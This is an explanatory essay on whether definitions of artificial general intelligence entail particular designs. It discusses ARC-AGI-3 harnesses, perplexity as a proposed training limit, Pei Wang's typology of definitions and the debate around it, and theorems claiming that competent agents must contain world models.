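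OpenAI had made the case for such a harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved old problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. It explained that the model kept losing its earlier reasoning. Once Sol could keep that reasoning, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI's argument is easy to sympathize with, because a tester who erased a person's train of thought after every move, and left only a notepad, would not claim to be measuring that person's ability to play.

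The argument for the standard harness is that it treats every company's model alike. An adapter that fits only one company's models makes comparisons unreliable. Constantin notes that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large jump in under two months.

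A test can treat every system the same way and still favor some designs. A harness that preserves only written notes suits a system that remembers by writing notes, but handicaps one that stores what it learns in an internal state, as animals do and many proposed alternatives to LLMs would. Because the handicap comes from the interface, it can arise even when the test's designers have no preference about architecture.

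The harness can also contain a good part of the strategy. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues left the models unchanged and added software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. The designers supplied a scientific method that works for many games, which is more help than keeping a memory intact but less than supplying the answers. It is unclear whether the credit belongs to the model, but the model and harness together are certainly a system that can play the games.

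A tester can deal with this by naming the exact system tested, including the harness, and the goal remains separable from the method. But the tester can't attribute the score to Astra alone. The higher score also wouldn't settle whether Astra is an AGI. The AGI Society notes that ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

### A measure tied to one design

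In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that does depend on the method. His post *Perplexity and Intelligence* starts from the view that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because anyone who can predict a text well can give its likely words short codes and store it in less space.

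Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that make up a text. Their ideal codes are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, an average of 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

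*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the core of Pachocki's proposal. He thinks perplexity could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence", and expects transformative new abilities when its logarithm falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. If he is using natural logarithms, as researchers normally do, that is a perplexity of about 2. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

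Compared with the definitions of AGI, this is the engine-speed type of target, because a system has a perplexity only if it assigns probabilities to text. Pei Wang's reasoning program doesn't, and neither did the program that won the first ARC contest. Even among LLMs, perplexity depends on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One divides the passage into 130 tokens and has a loss of 1.54 per token, while the other divides it into 200 and has a loss of 1.00. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

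Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies toward more reinforcement learning. It would miss those capabilities because loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict text, and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that then teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems.

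Pretraining loss misses much of the difference in capability between OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A model with a lower loss can even have a lower capability score. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876 against about 0.90, but scored lower on capability, at 137, according to a Chinese summary of Kaplan's figures, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He still thinks the measure is highly useful, and pretraining has improved quickly again since then.

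Pachocki can reply that he was proposing a limit for companies that all build LLMs, not defining AGI. A measure tied to LLMs suits that purpose because companies already compute it and it has remained useful while many tests of ability have become too easy. He also asked for other measurements.

But a limit on one quantity encourages people to improve the others. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, abilities had grown 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not take for granted, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The cap would not apply at all to a developer who reached the same abilities with a system that never predicted text, because that system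 would have no perplexity to report.

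## The case that each definition favors its own method

A target stated as a perplexity score openly favors one method. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang argues that definitions of intelligence also favor particular methods, though usually less openly. If he is right, a researcher who adopts a definition has already made some of the main design decisions, and rival definitions lead to different kinds of machine.

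Wang's argument concerns working definitions, which set the aim of a project. A dictionary definition only records how people use a word, and an easy one for AI is "what AI researchers have been doing." A journal editor can use that to decide whether a paper belongs to the field, but a team that adopted it as a goal would have to pursue everything the field has tried. Wang thinks every AI researcher has a working definition, even those who consider discussing definitions a waste of time, because their choice of problems and tests reveals one.

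Each of these definitions keeps some features of the human mind and drops others. One researcher keeps the wiring of the brain, another only the ability to solve hard problems, and another a general rule for making good decisions. A feature that is essential under one definition can be irrelevant or even harmful under another, so the definitions lead to conflicting design decisions. Wang concludes that no system can satisfy all of them equally well, and that progress toward one need not be progress toward another.

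Wang compares working definitions by four criteria that Carnap used when he defined probability: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. By "fruitful" Wang means, among other things, that builders can use the definition to decide which features of the mind to reproduce and which to leave out. Anyone who accepts this criterion has already conceded much of his conclusion, because a definition that left the method entirely open would score badly on it. Morris and colleagues, who want to judge systems without regard to mechanism, would count that openness as a merit. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also starts from Carnap's criteria but arrives at a different definition. He wants to compare people and machines fairly, while Wang wants to build something. Wang expects such differences because he thinks researchers agree that the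 criteria matter but weigh them differently.

### Five ways to resemble a mind

Wang describes any agent, human or machine, by its sequences of percepts (P), internal states (S) and actions (A). Lowercase p and a stand for a single percept and a single action. Each type of definition specifies how a computer (C) must resemble a human (H) to count as intelligent. The examples in the table come mostly from Wang's online introduction to AGI.

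| Type | What must be similar | Examples | Standard objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Sᶜ ≈ Sᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the brain's cortex | A machine may not need the brain's biological details |
| Behavior | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | Turing's test, ChatGPT | Human behavior also reflects human bodies and cultures |
| Capability | pᵢᶜ ≈ pⱼᴴ and aᵢᶜ ≈ aⱼᴴ, for some moments *i* and *j* | IBM's Watson, AlphaGo | No particular set of problems defines intelligence, and specialized solutions lack generality |
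| Function | fᶜ ≈ fᴴ, where aᵢᶜ = fᶜ(pᵢᶜ) and aⱼᴴ = fᴴ(pⱼᴴ) | Soar, a cognitive architecture | Functions that researchers develop separately are hard to combine |
| Principle | Fᶜ ≈ Fᴴ, where Aᶜ = Fᶜ(Pᶜ) and Aᴴ = Fᴴ(Pᴴ) | AIXI, NARS | Intelligence may be too varied for a single theory |

A capability definition requires only that the machine, at some moment, gives the same solution as a person to the same problem. A function definition requires a whole mapping from problems to answers, as in face recognition. A principle definition uses a function, F, that maps everything the agent has experienced to everything it does, so it describes how experience shapes behavior over a lifetime.

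Suppose someone asks a machine for the capital of Australia. Under a behavior definition, it should hesitate and then say "Sydney" about as often as people do. Under a capability definition, it should say "Canberra". Under a principle definition such as Wang's, the right answer depends on what the machine has learned. If it has read only sports pages, "Sydney" may be a reasonable guess, as long as it changes its answer after seeing an atlas. Whether a programmer should remove the wrong answer therefore depends on the definition.

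Capability definitions have a further problem, which AI researchers call the AI effect. If AI means getting computers to solve problems that only people can solve, then every success removes a problem from the list, and AI becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet". Many researchers complain that this denies them credit. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang says he thinks it is fair, because solving a problem takes intelligence when nobody knows how to do it, but only computation once there is a reliable procedure.

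The types of definition also lead to different expectations about superintelligence. Under a capability definition, machines can become far more intelligent than people because the set of problems they can solve keeps growing. Wang thinks principle definitions rule out a superintelligence that we could not comprehend, because a machine might be more powerful than we are but would still follow principles we already understood. This argument is less convincing for universal intelligence, a principle definition that gives humans no special place on its scale.

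Some systems are hard to assign to one type. Wang lists ChatGPT under behavior, but OpenAI's description of GPT-4, which he quotes, emphasizes its scores on professional and academic exams, which measure capabilities. OpenAI also tries to train away many common human mistakes, which someone aiming for human behavior would keep.

### Rome, the elephant and Mount Lu

Wang thinks the different approaches to AI lead to different destinations, and that each definition describes the whole mind from one viewpoint. He therefore rejects two old sayings that researchers often use to play down their differences. One is that all roads lead to Rome, which implies that the approaches differ only in their route. The other is the story of the blind men who each touched a different part of an elephant, which implies that each approach has part of the truth and that someone will eventually put the parts together.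 Wang prefers a poem by Su Shi, an eleventh-century Chinese writer, about Mount Lu, which looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Joining a carving of the range to a carving of the cliff would not produce the mountain.

Wang's main example is brain simulation. He argues that even an accurate simulation of the brain might behave quite differently from a person, because human behavior also depends on the body and on experience. Many people assume instead that such a simulation would automatically produce human behavior and everything else we associate with intelligence.

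That is true of a brain simulated on its own, but the structure definition in Wang's notation requires similar percepts and actions as well as similar states. Any system that meets it therefore also meets the behavior definition, which requires only similar percepts and actions. A system whose actions always match a person's will also match the person's solutions to problems, which is all the capability definition requires. In theory, then, one method can satisfy several definitions, even if it is extremely expensive.

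The reverse is not true, since a chess program can find a grandmaster's move without resembling the grandmaster in any other way. The behavior and principle definitions conflict most sharply. A machine that learns from its own experience should not behave like a person, because its experience is different from a person's.

Wang says only that the definitions "often (though not always)" require different design decisions, and he allows a project to have several aims if one takes priority. His argument supports the conclusion that the best way to satisfy one definition is usually a poor way to satisfy another. That is enough to keep research programs separate, but it doesn't rule out that success in one could count as success in another.

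Even researchers who share a definition do not always share a method. According to Wang, those who define intelligence as a collection of functions have followed at least two strategies. Some, such as Ronald Brachman, would develop the functions separately and then connect them. Others, such as Allen Newell, would design the overall architecture first and then build modules to fit it.

### Five definitions and their designs

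Several researchers have proposed both a definition of AGI and a design for it, so it is possible to check how closely the two are connected. The definition might entail the design, so that no other design could satisfy it, or it might only make the design attractive. The researcher might also have chosen the definition to suit an existing design.

#### Newell and Simon: symbol systems

Newell and Herbert Simon, who built the General Problem Solver, defined "general intelligent action" in 1976 as action with the same scope as human action. They meant that in any real situation, the system can behave in ways that suit its own ends and the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. They then proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which states that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system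 contains physical patterns, called symbols, that it can combine into larger expressions, and processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. "Necessary" means that any system capable of general intelligent action will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to act this way.

Newell and Simon presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim, comparing it to the biological doctrine that all living things consist of cells. The hypothesis connects the goal to the method, and evidence could overturn that connection. The definition therefore does not entail the design, since the hypothesis would then be true by definition.

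It is hard to say what evidence would refute the physical symbol system hypothesis, because "symbol system" has a loose and a strict reading. Every program on a digital computer manipulates bits, so on the loose reading even a neural network is a symbol system and the hypothesis excludes very little. On the strict reading, the symbols have to stand for things such as a goal or a chess piece. A neural network that had no such symbols and still acted with human scope would show that symbol systems are not necessary for general intelligence.

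#### Hutter: AIXI

Universal intelligence comes closest to entailing a design, because AIXI is by construction the agent with the highest score. But no one can build AIXI, and among systems that people can build, those that collect more reward score higher, whatever their architecture. Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most time *t* per step. He proved that it is more intelligent, in his sense, than any other agent within those limits. But its computing time per step grows in proportion to *t* × 2ˡ. Even if *l* is only 100 bits, far too short for a useful program, that is about 10³⁰ times *t*.

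The definition therefore gives engineers an ideal but little practical help. It may still influence their choice of method, because it treats every goal as a reward to maximize, which makes reinforcement learning seem like the natural approach. AIXI also predates the measure.

#### Wang: NARS

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and he argues from this definition to the design of NARS, his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. On this definition, an intelligent system cannot count on having a procedure for every problem, or enough time to run it, so its designers should give it small, general steps that it can combine in a new way for each case. Wang thinks this "naturally suggests" a reasoning system whose rules apply to any subject.

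NARS stores its knowledge as statements that relate one term to another, such as "swans are white". It gives each statement two numbers that summarize the evidence, instead of marking it simply true or false. The frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. The confidence depends on the amount of evidence, *w*, and is usually *w* / (*w* + 1). After one white swan, "swans are white" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. After nine white swans and one black one, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. A single probability of 0.9 would not show how many swans had been observed.

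The inference rules include deduction, induction (generalizing from cases) and abduction (guessing an explanation). NARS usually works on many tasks at once and gives more time to those with higher priority, which it estimates from experience. It also forgets, and if someone asks it the same question twice, it may follow a different line of reasoning and give a different answer. Wang accepts this as a consequence of working with too little time, and he says that NARS reproduces several human biases and fallacies for similar reasons. An engineer who wanted a reliable product would probably treat the inconsistent answers and the biases as bugs.

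Wang's definition does not entail NARS, and he says NARS may not be the only way to implement it. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020) largely agrees with the definition, but his own system, AERA, has a different design. According to Wang's introduction, AERA starts from a small amount of code and builds many small models of cause and effect from experience.

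But Wang's definition already contains part of a method. He writes that it defines intelligence as "a methodology of problem-solving" that differs fundamentally from computation, which he takes to mean carrying out a predetermined procedure. He published the definition and an account of NARS in the same work in 1995, so it is hard to tell whether one came from the other.

#### Chollet: program synthesis

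Chollet measures skill-acquisition efficiency by the lengths of programs, so it is natural to think of solving a puzzle as finding a short program. This makes program synthesis an attractive method, and he recommended it in the same paper that introduced the definition. But the definition doesn't rule out other methods, because his formula applies to any system that learns, including the LLM-based ones that did unexpectedly well on the ARC tests.

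#### LeCun: world models

The 2026 paper that LeCun co-wrote defines "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and to fill gaps where people have no skill. LeCun favors a design built around a world model. In his 2022 proposal, one network turns an observation, such as a video clip, into a list of numbers summarizing it. A second network takes this summary and a possible action, and predicts the summary of what will happen next. Predicting summaries instead of every pixel lets the system ignore irrelevant detail, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. The system chooses what to do by trying out sequences of actions in the model and picking the one with the best predicted result.

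A machine that can rehearse its actions this way should need fewer attempts in the real world. This makes world models attractive to anyone who wants adaptable machines, but a system that learned just as well without one would also satisfy the definition. LeCun had proposed the architecture four years before the definition.

#### Which came first

The definition did not clearly come before the design in any of these five cases. Newell and Simon had been building symbolic programs for about twenty years when they defined general intelligent action. This pattern might arise because researchers choose goals that make their own work look good, or because they sometimes express an idea about how minds work first as a program or an equation and only later as a definition.

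The five cases are also a biased sample, because all of these researchers had a design to promote. Morris and colleagues proposed their grid, and Hendrycks and colleagues proposed their ten domains, without recommending any architecture. The close match between definitions and designs in the five cases may therefore be due more to who wrote the definitions than to a general feature of definitions.

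### The debate in 2020

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* invited 110 experts to comment on Wang's article and published 20 commentaries in 2020. The commentators did not agree on how to define AI.

Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts that working definitions can help to focus research but objects to using a narrow one to decide what counts as AI. He prefers a "big tent" in which researchers pursue different goals, with or without a definition. He also doubts that AI is a thing to be built, let alone a single thing. He praises Wang's definition as "very well-paired" with Wang's research program, but complains that readers need two and a half pages of explanation to understand it, which counts against its exactness.

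Stone can agree with Wang that different definitions lead to different research, but they disagree about whether this is a problem. Wang believes it leaves the field without a common theory or agreed tests. He also believes that researchers in other sciences at least agree on which problems to study. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, replies that fragmentation has not seriously held back mathematics or physics. Wang's contrast with other sciences also seems too strong. Wang cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, but Kuhn held that supporters of rival paradigms often disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution.

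Rapaport also challenges the distinction between intelligence and computation. AI researchers have long used heuristics, and he defines a heuristic as an exact procedure for a different problem whose answer is good enough for the original one. A delivery company might replace "find the shortest route through 50 towns" with "always drive to the nearest town you haven't visited". The replacement is completely predetermined, yet it copes with a shortage of time. Wang could answer that it never learns from its mistakes, but then his definition would depend mainly on adaptation, and the contrast with computation would matter less.

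Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, think Wang's definition leaves out some intelligent systems. They call one kind "resilient experts". A bee finds its way by landmarks, the sun's position, polarized light and a record of its own movements, so it rarely lacks the means to navigate. Crosby and Shevlin imagine a creature equally well equipped for everything it does. It would never face insufficient knowledge or resources, but they would still call it intelligent. A "fragile genius", by contrast, might be a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but cannot reliably get food or clothes. They add that most of us are fragile geniuses, because we would struggle to survive without our culture and technology.

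The composer is the easier case for Wang. Nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony, so anyone who composes one works with insufficient knowledge. The expert is harder to explain. Wang says his assumption concerns a system's overall situation, not every task. That accounts for the bee, but the imagined creature lacks nothing in any part of its life, so he would have to call its abilities instinct, however impressive they were.

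Crosby and Shevlin would change the definition to give more weight to success at complex tasks. They point out that the change would bring the definition closer to research on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. Their proposal supports Wang's view that definitions and methods are linked, since a small change in the definition would make a different research program look like the right one.

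Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter objected in 2007 that resource limits do not belong in a definition of intelligence. Wang replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system does not necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow. The second claim is probably true of NARS. But Hutter designed AIXItl to approach AIXI as its limits on time and program length rise, so whether the difference disappears depends on the design.

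Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." According to a summary of his commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, a system has goals if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. For someone who wants a warm room, it is useful to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the temperature at 20 degrees. A repairer needs to know about its switches and wires and does not need to think of it as having a goal.

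Sutton's definition is almost the opposite of Wang's approach, because it makes disregard for mechanism part of having a goal. Whether a thermostat has a goal then depends on who is looking at it, which seems odd for a scientific definition. This is less of a problem for more capable systems, because even a programmer who knows every line of a chess program will usually predict its next move best by assuming that it wants to win. The definition also suits Sutton's own field, since reinforcement learning is a method for getting systems to achieve goals.

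Wang replied to the commentaries in the same journal and kept his definition, though he had never claimed that it was the only correct one. At the end of his article, he accepts that every working definition has some value and that researchers may choose their own, but he asks them to recognize that the definitions are ultimately incompatible.

### Whether a definition should tell engineers what to build

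*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) criticizes performance-based definitions for leaving the method open, which others see as a strength. On its account, defining AGI as outperforming people at most valuable work, or as reaching some percentile of a human sample, gives researchers no guidance on what to work on next. Chen, Belkin and their colleagues concede in *Nature* that nobody has a detailed account of how the abilities of language models emerged, but they still judge the models by performance. Subasioglu and Subasioglu conclude instead that a field that can't explain its successes has no principled way to plan its next decade of research.

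One proposed definition of "True Intelligence" has five architectural requirements. A system must combine its senses in a shared representation, have built-in directives that motivate it, and keep revising its own network of concepts. It also needs many interconnected specialist modules and an "orchestration layer" that decides which information gets the system's full attention. A sixth component, interconnectedness, is supposed to emerge from the others, but the researchers who proposed the definition admit they cannot measure it independently.

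The orchestration layer comes largely from global workspace theory, a psychological theory of consciousness. In this theory, the mind contains many specialists that work in parallel. Some of their information enters a workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the specialists. Many of today's leading language models also contain specialists, called experts, and a router that selects some of them for each token. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that such a model still falls short because it has no limited workspace and does not broadcast the contents back to the experts. They base this judgment on the model's architecture, without considering how well it performs.

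A common reply is that a goal can be defined without specifying how to reach it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence with engines. An engine is anything that turns other forms of energy into motion, but rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have very little in common inside. An engineer can learn how to build an engine from physics and experiments, so the definition doesn't need to explain it.

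Subasioglu and Subasioglu have another objection, which this reply does not answer. A test score reflects both a system's ability to learn and the material it has already seen. People don't consider an adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject they have never encountered, but a low score cannot show whether a machine lacks ability or only lacked the relevant training data. This is a serious problem for a simple performance test, but it is not a reason to specify an architecture, because Chollet's definition also separates learning from prior knowledge and experience, and it applies to any design.

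The proposal makes more sense as a different goal. Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking the way people do. They want the human-like kind, so requirements about mechanism belong in their goal, just as flapping wings belong in the goal of flying like a bird. They admit that their definition is a stipulation and leave open whether a system that met all five architectural requirements would be truly intelligent.

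Researchers who want to test an architecture need a definition of intelligence that leaves open whether a machine built that way is intelligent. Suppose a laboratory built a machine with all five features of its proposed architecture, and it learned no faster than a system without them. If "intelligence" meant having those features, the machine would be a success by definition. To find out whether the architecture had failed, the laboratory would need a standard that didn't mention the architecture, such as how quickly the machine learned an unfamiliar job.

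## What broad competence requires of any design

A goal can restrict what engineers build without specifying an architecture. A vehicle that must reach 300 kilometers an hour, for example, needs enough power to overcome air resistance at that speed. This is a functional requirement, while an architectural requirement would name the type of engine. For AGI, "it must contain a world model" is a functional requirement, while "it must be a transformer" (the type of neural network behind most LLMs) and "it must be a logic engine" are architectural ones.

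A task can rule out some designs without determining which of the others to use. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a small world in which two places look identical but call for different actions. A machine that has no memory and always responds the same way to the same sight will do the same thing in both places and never reach its goal. Either memory or choosing actions at random would solve the problem, so the task excludes machines that have neither.

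Several theorems aim at a stronger conclusion, that any sufficiently competent system must contain a model of its surroundings.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known early attempt to prove that good regulation requires building a model. A regulator is anything that controls outcomes despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or the brain of a hunter aiming at a passing pheasant. Such a proof would also tell neuroscientists something about what a brain must do.

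In Conant and Ashby's setup, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning they minimize its entropy. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become more varied. The theorem states that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state.

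To prove this, suppose that in some state one of the best regulators sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator was not one of the best. All the responses that one of the best regulators gives in a particular state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so a designer can keep one and discard the rest.

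Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem proves much less than the title of their paper suggests. Suppose a thermostat sets the heater to high in cold weather, low in mild weather and off in warm weather, and the room always stays at 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby would call this rule a model of the weather, but it can't predict tomorrow's weather or how warm the room would get at another setting. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher quoted in a discussion of *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, said the theorem has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a math paper.

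Richens and Everitt (2024) add in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the rule can be trivial. If one heater setting suits all weather, a thermostat that never reacts qualifies. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, since a heater that kept the room at exactly 45 degrees would get a perfect score. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex.

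Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They start with a set of combined states of a machine and its surroundings from which everything stays within acceptable limits forever. An observer can interpret the machine in a given state as believing that its surroundings are in one of the conditions the set pairs with that state. These beliefs always update consistently because the system never leaves the set.

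But the beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can credit it with a single permanent belief, that the door is in one of the conditions from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues conclude that their theorem gives designers no reason to start by building a model. The requirement doesn't rule out any serious design for AGI, since even a doorstop can meet it.

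### Adapting to change requires causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt prove more by assuming more about the agent. Their agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not change the relevant facts. Someone changes the world and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must decide without retraining. Suppose the agent still makes the best possible decision after every such change to any relevant variable, and after every random mixture of these changes. In almost all decision problems, an observer who knows the agent's goal can then work out the complete causal model from its decisions. The model includes every variable that affects how good the decisions are, and shows which variables influence which and how strongly. If the decisions fall slightly short of the best, the observer gets an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

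The proof works by finding the point where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a medical program decides whether to discharge patients. It scores 1 if it discharges someone whose infection has cleared or keeps someone whose infection persists, and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to find *p*, the probability that a certain drug clears the infection, but can only watch the program's decisions.

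The program moves to a ward where a share *q* of the patients have taken the drug and the rest have a strain that never clears. It is given *q* but can't tell which patients took the drug. Discharging a patient scores *q* × *p* on average, while keeping one scores 1 − *q* × *p*, so the best policy is to discharge when *q* × *p* exceeds 1/2. If the program starts discharging patients when *q* reaches 62.5%, *p* must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The observer can find the recovery rate without the drug in a similar way, and any difference between the two rates shows that the drug affects recovery.

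This result restricts the training as well as the finished system. Data that records only which things occur together usually can't show which causes the other, so no training procedure can produce such an agent from that data alone unless the designers add assumptions that determine the direction of cause and effect. The restriction applies equally to neural networks and symbolic programs.

The required robustness is extreme, however, and no person has it in any complicated field. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to need only part of the causal model. Their theorems also exclude decisions that affect the world in ways that matter to the goal, which are most of the decisions an autonomous agent makes.

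### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action, never changes. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

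The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. A world model is an estimate of each probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine every such probability with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

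If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 101 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.065. For an agent that guarantees only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the limit is 0.20, but it falls back to 0.065 if the agent can maintain that rate on goals ten times as deep. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore know its environment well if it maintains its success rate on very long tasks. But even a perfect agent can still be badly wrong about rare events. If *P* is 0.001, its error limit at *n* = 101 is 0.0045, more than four times *P*.

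In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer who doesn't know this gives it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then get at most *r* openings in ten pushes, or press a green button and then get more than *r*. The button it presses first shows the observer which bet it has chosen.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings (red) | Chance of more than *r* (green) | Best choice |
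|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

From the switch to red at 7, the observer can infer that the median number of openings is seven, so the door must open on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes and a switch at 70, the range would narrow to between 69.4% and 70.4%. The observer learns less from a less competent robot, which may switch at 6, 7 or 8 if it guarantees only half the best possible chance of success.

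Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment, and its average error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate outcome. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely success is. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer useful limits on the probabilities from its choices.

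Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything. Agents that act partly at random must guarantee more than half the best possible chance of success, because otherwise they could toss a coin between the two bets every time and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. If the robot would rather bet on three openings in a row than on one failure, but on one failure rather than four openings in a row, the door must open on between 68% and 72% of pushes.

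This extension covers even an agent that can't tell any states apart, which Cifuentes finds somewhat counterintuitive. Because the goals have no time limit, such an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until the right events happen. It needs to know the probability only to choose its first move. An agent may not need this knowledge if its goals refer to what it can observe, and Cifuentes thinks that penalizing slowness might also make the theorem fail.

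### What the theorem leaves open

In this theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. The information may sit in a separate module or be spread across a neural network. A giant table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also contain a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

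They conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning no way to train one without it learning how its environment works. This follows from their assumptions. They also say that the theorem motivates architectures with an explicit world model, such as LeCun's, but it supports this claim less strongly. If every competent agent ends up with a world model, having one does not distinguish LeCun's design. His design may still learn from less data or be easier to inspect, but only experiments can show that.

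People use the term "world model" for different things, which adds to the confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models that predict how an environment will change, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Evidence that an agent must know the probabilities of its environment does not show that it must be able to generate video.

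The theorem's assumptions also fit some definitions of AGI better than others. One assumption is that an agent can always return to an earlier state, but agents in the real world can break things beyond repair. The proof also relies on unusual goals that involve counting outcomes. An excellent nurse or accountant could do badly at such goals, so passing an employment test would not prove that a machine had an accurate world model in the theorem's sense. An agent that has to pursue long, unfamiliar goals reliably is much closer to the agent in the theorem.

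### Methods that are general in principle

Even if these requirements exclude few designs, a sufficiently general method might still settle which design to use. Leonid Levin described one such method in 1973, for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all possible programs in parallel, giving a program of *l* bits about 2^(−*l*) of the computing time, and stops when one produces a correct answer. If some *l*-bit program can find and check the answer in *t* steps, the whole search takes at most about 2ˡ × *t* steps.

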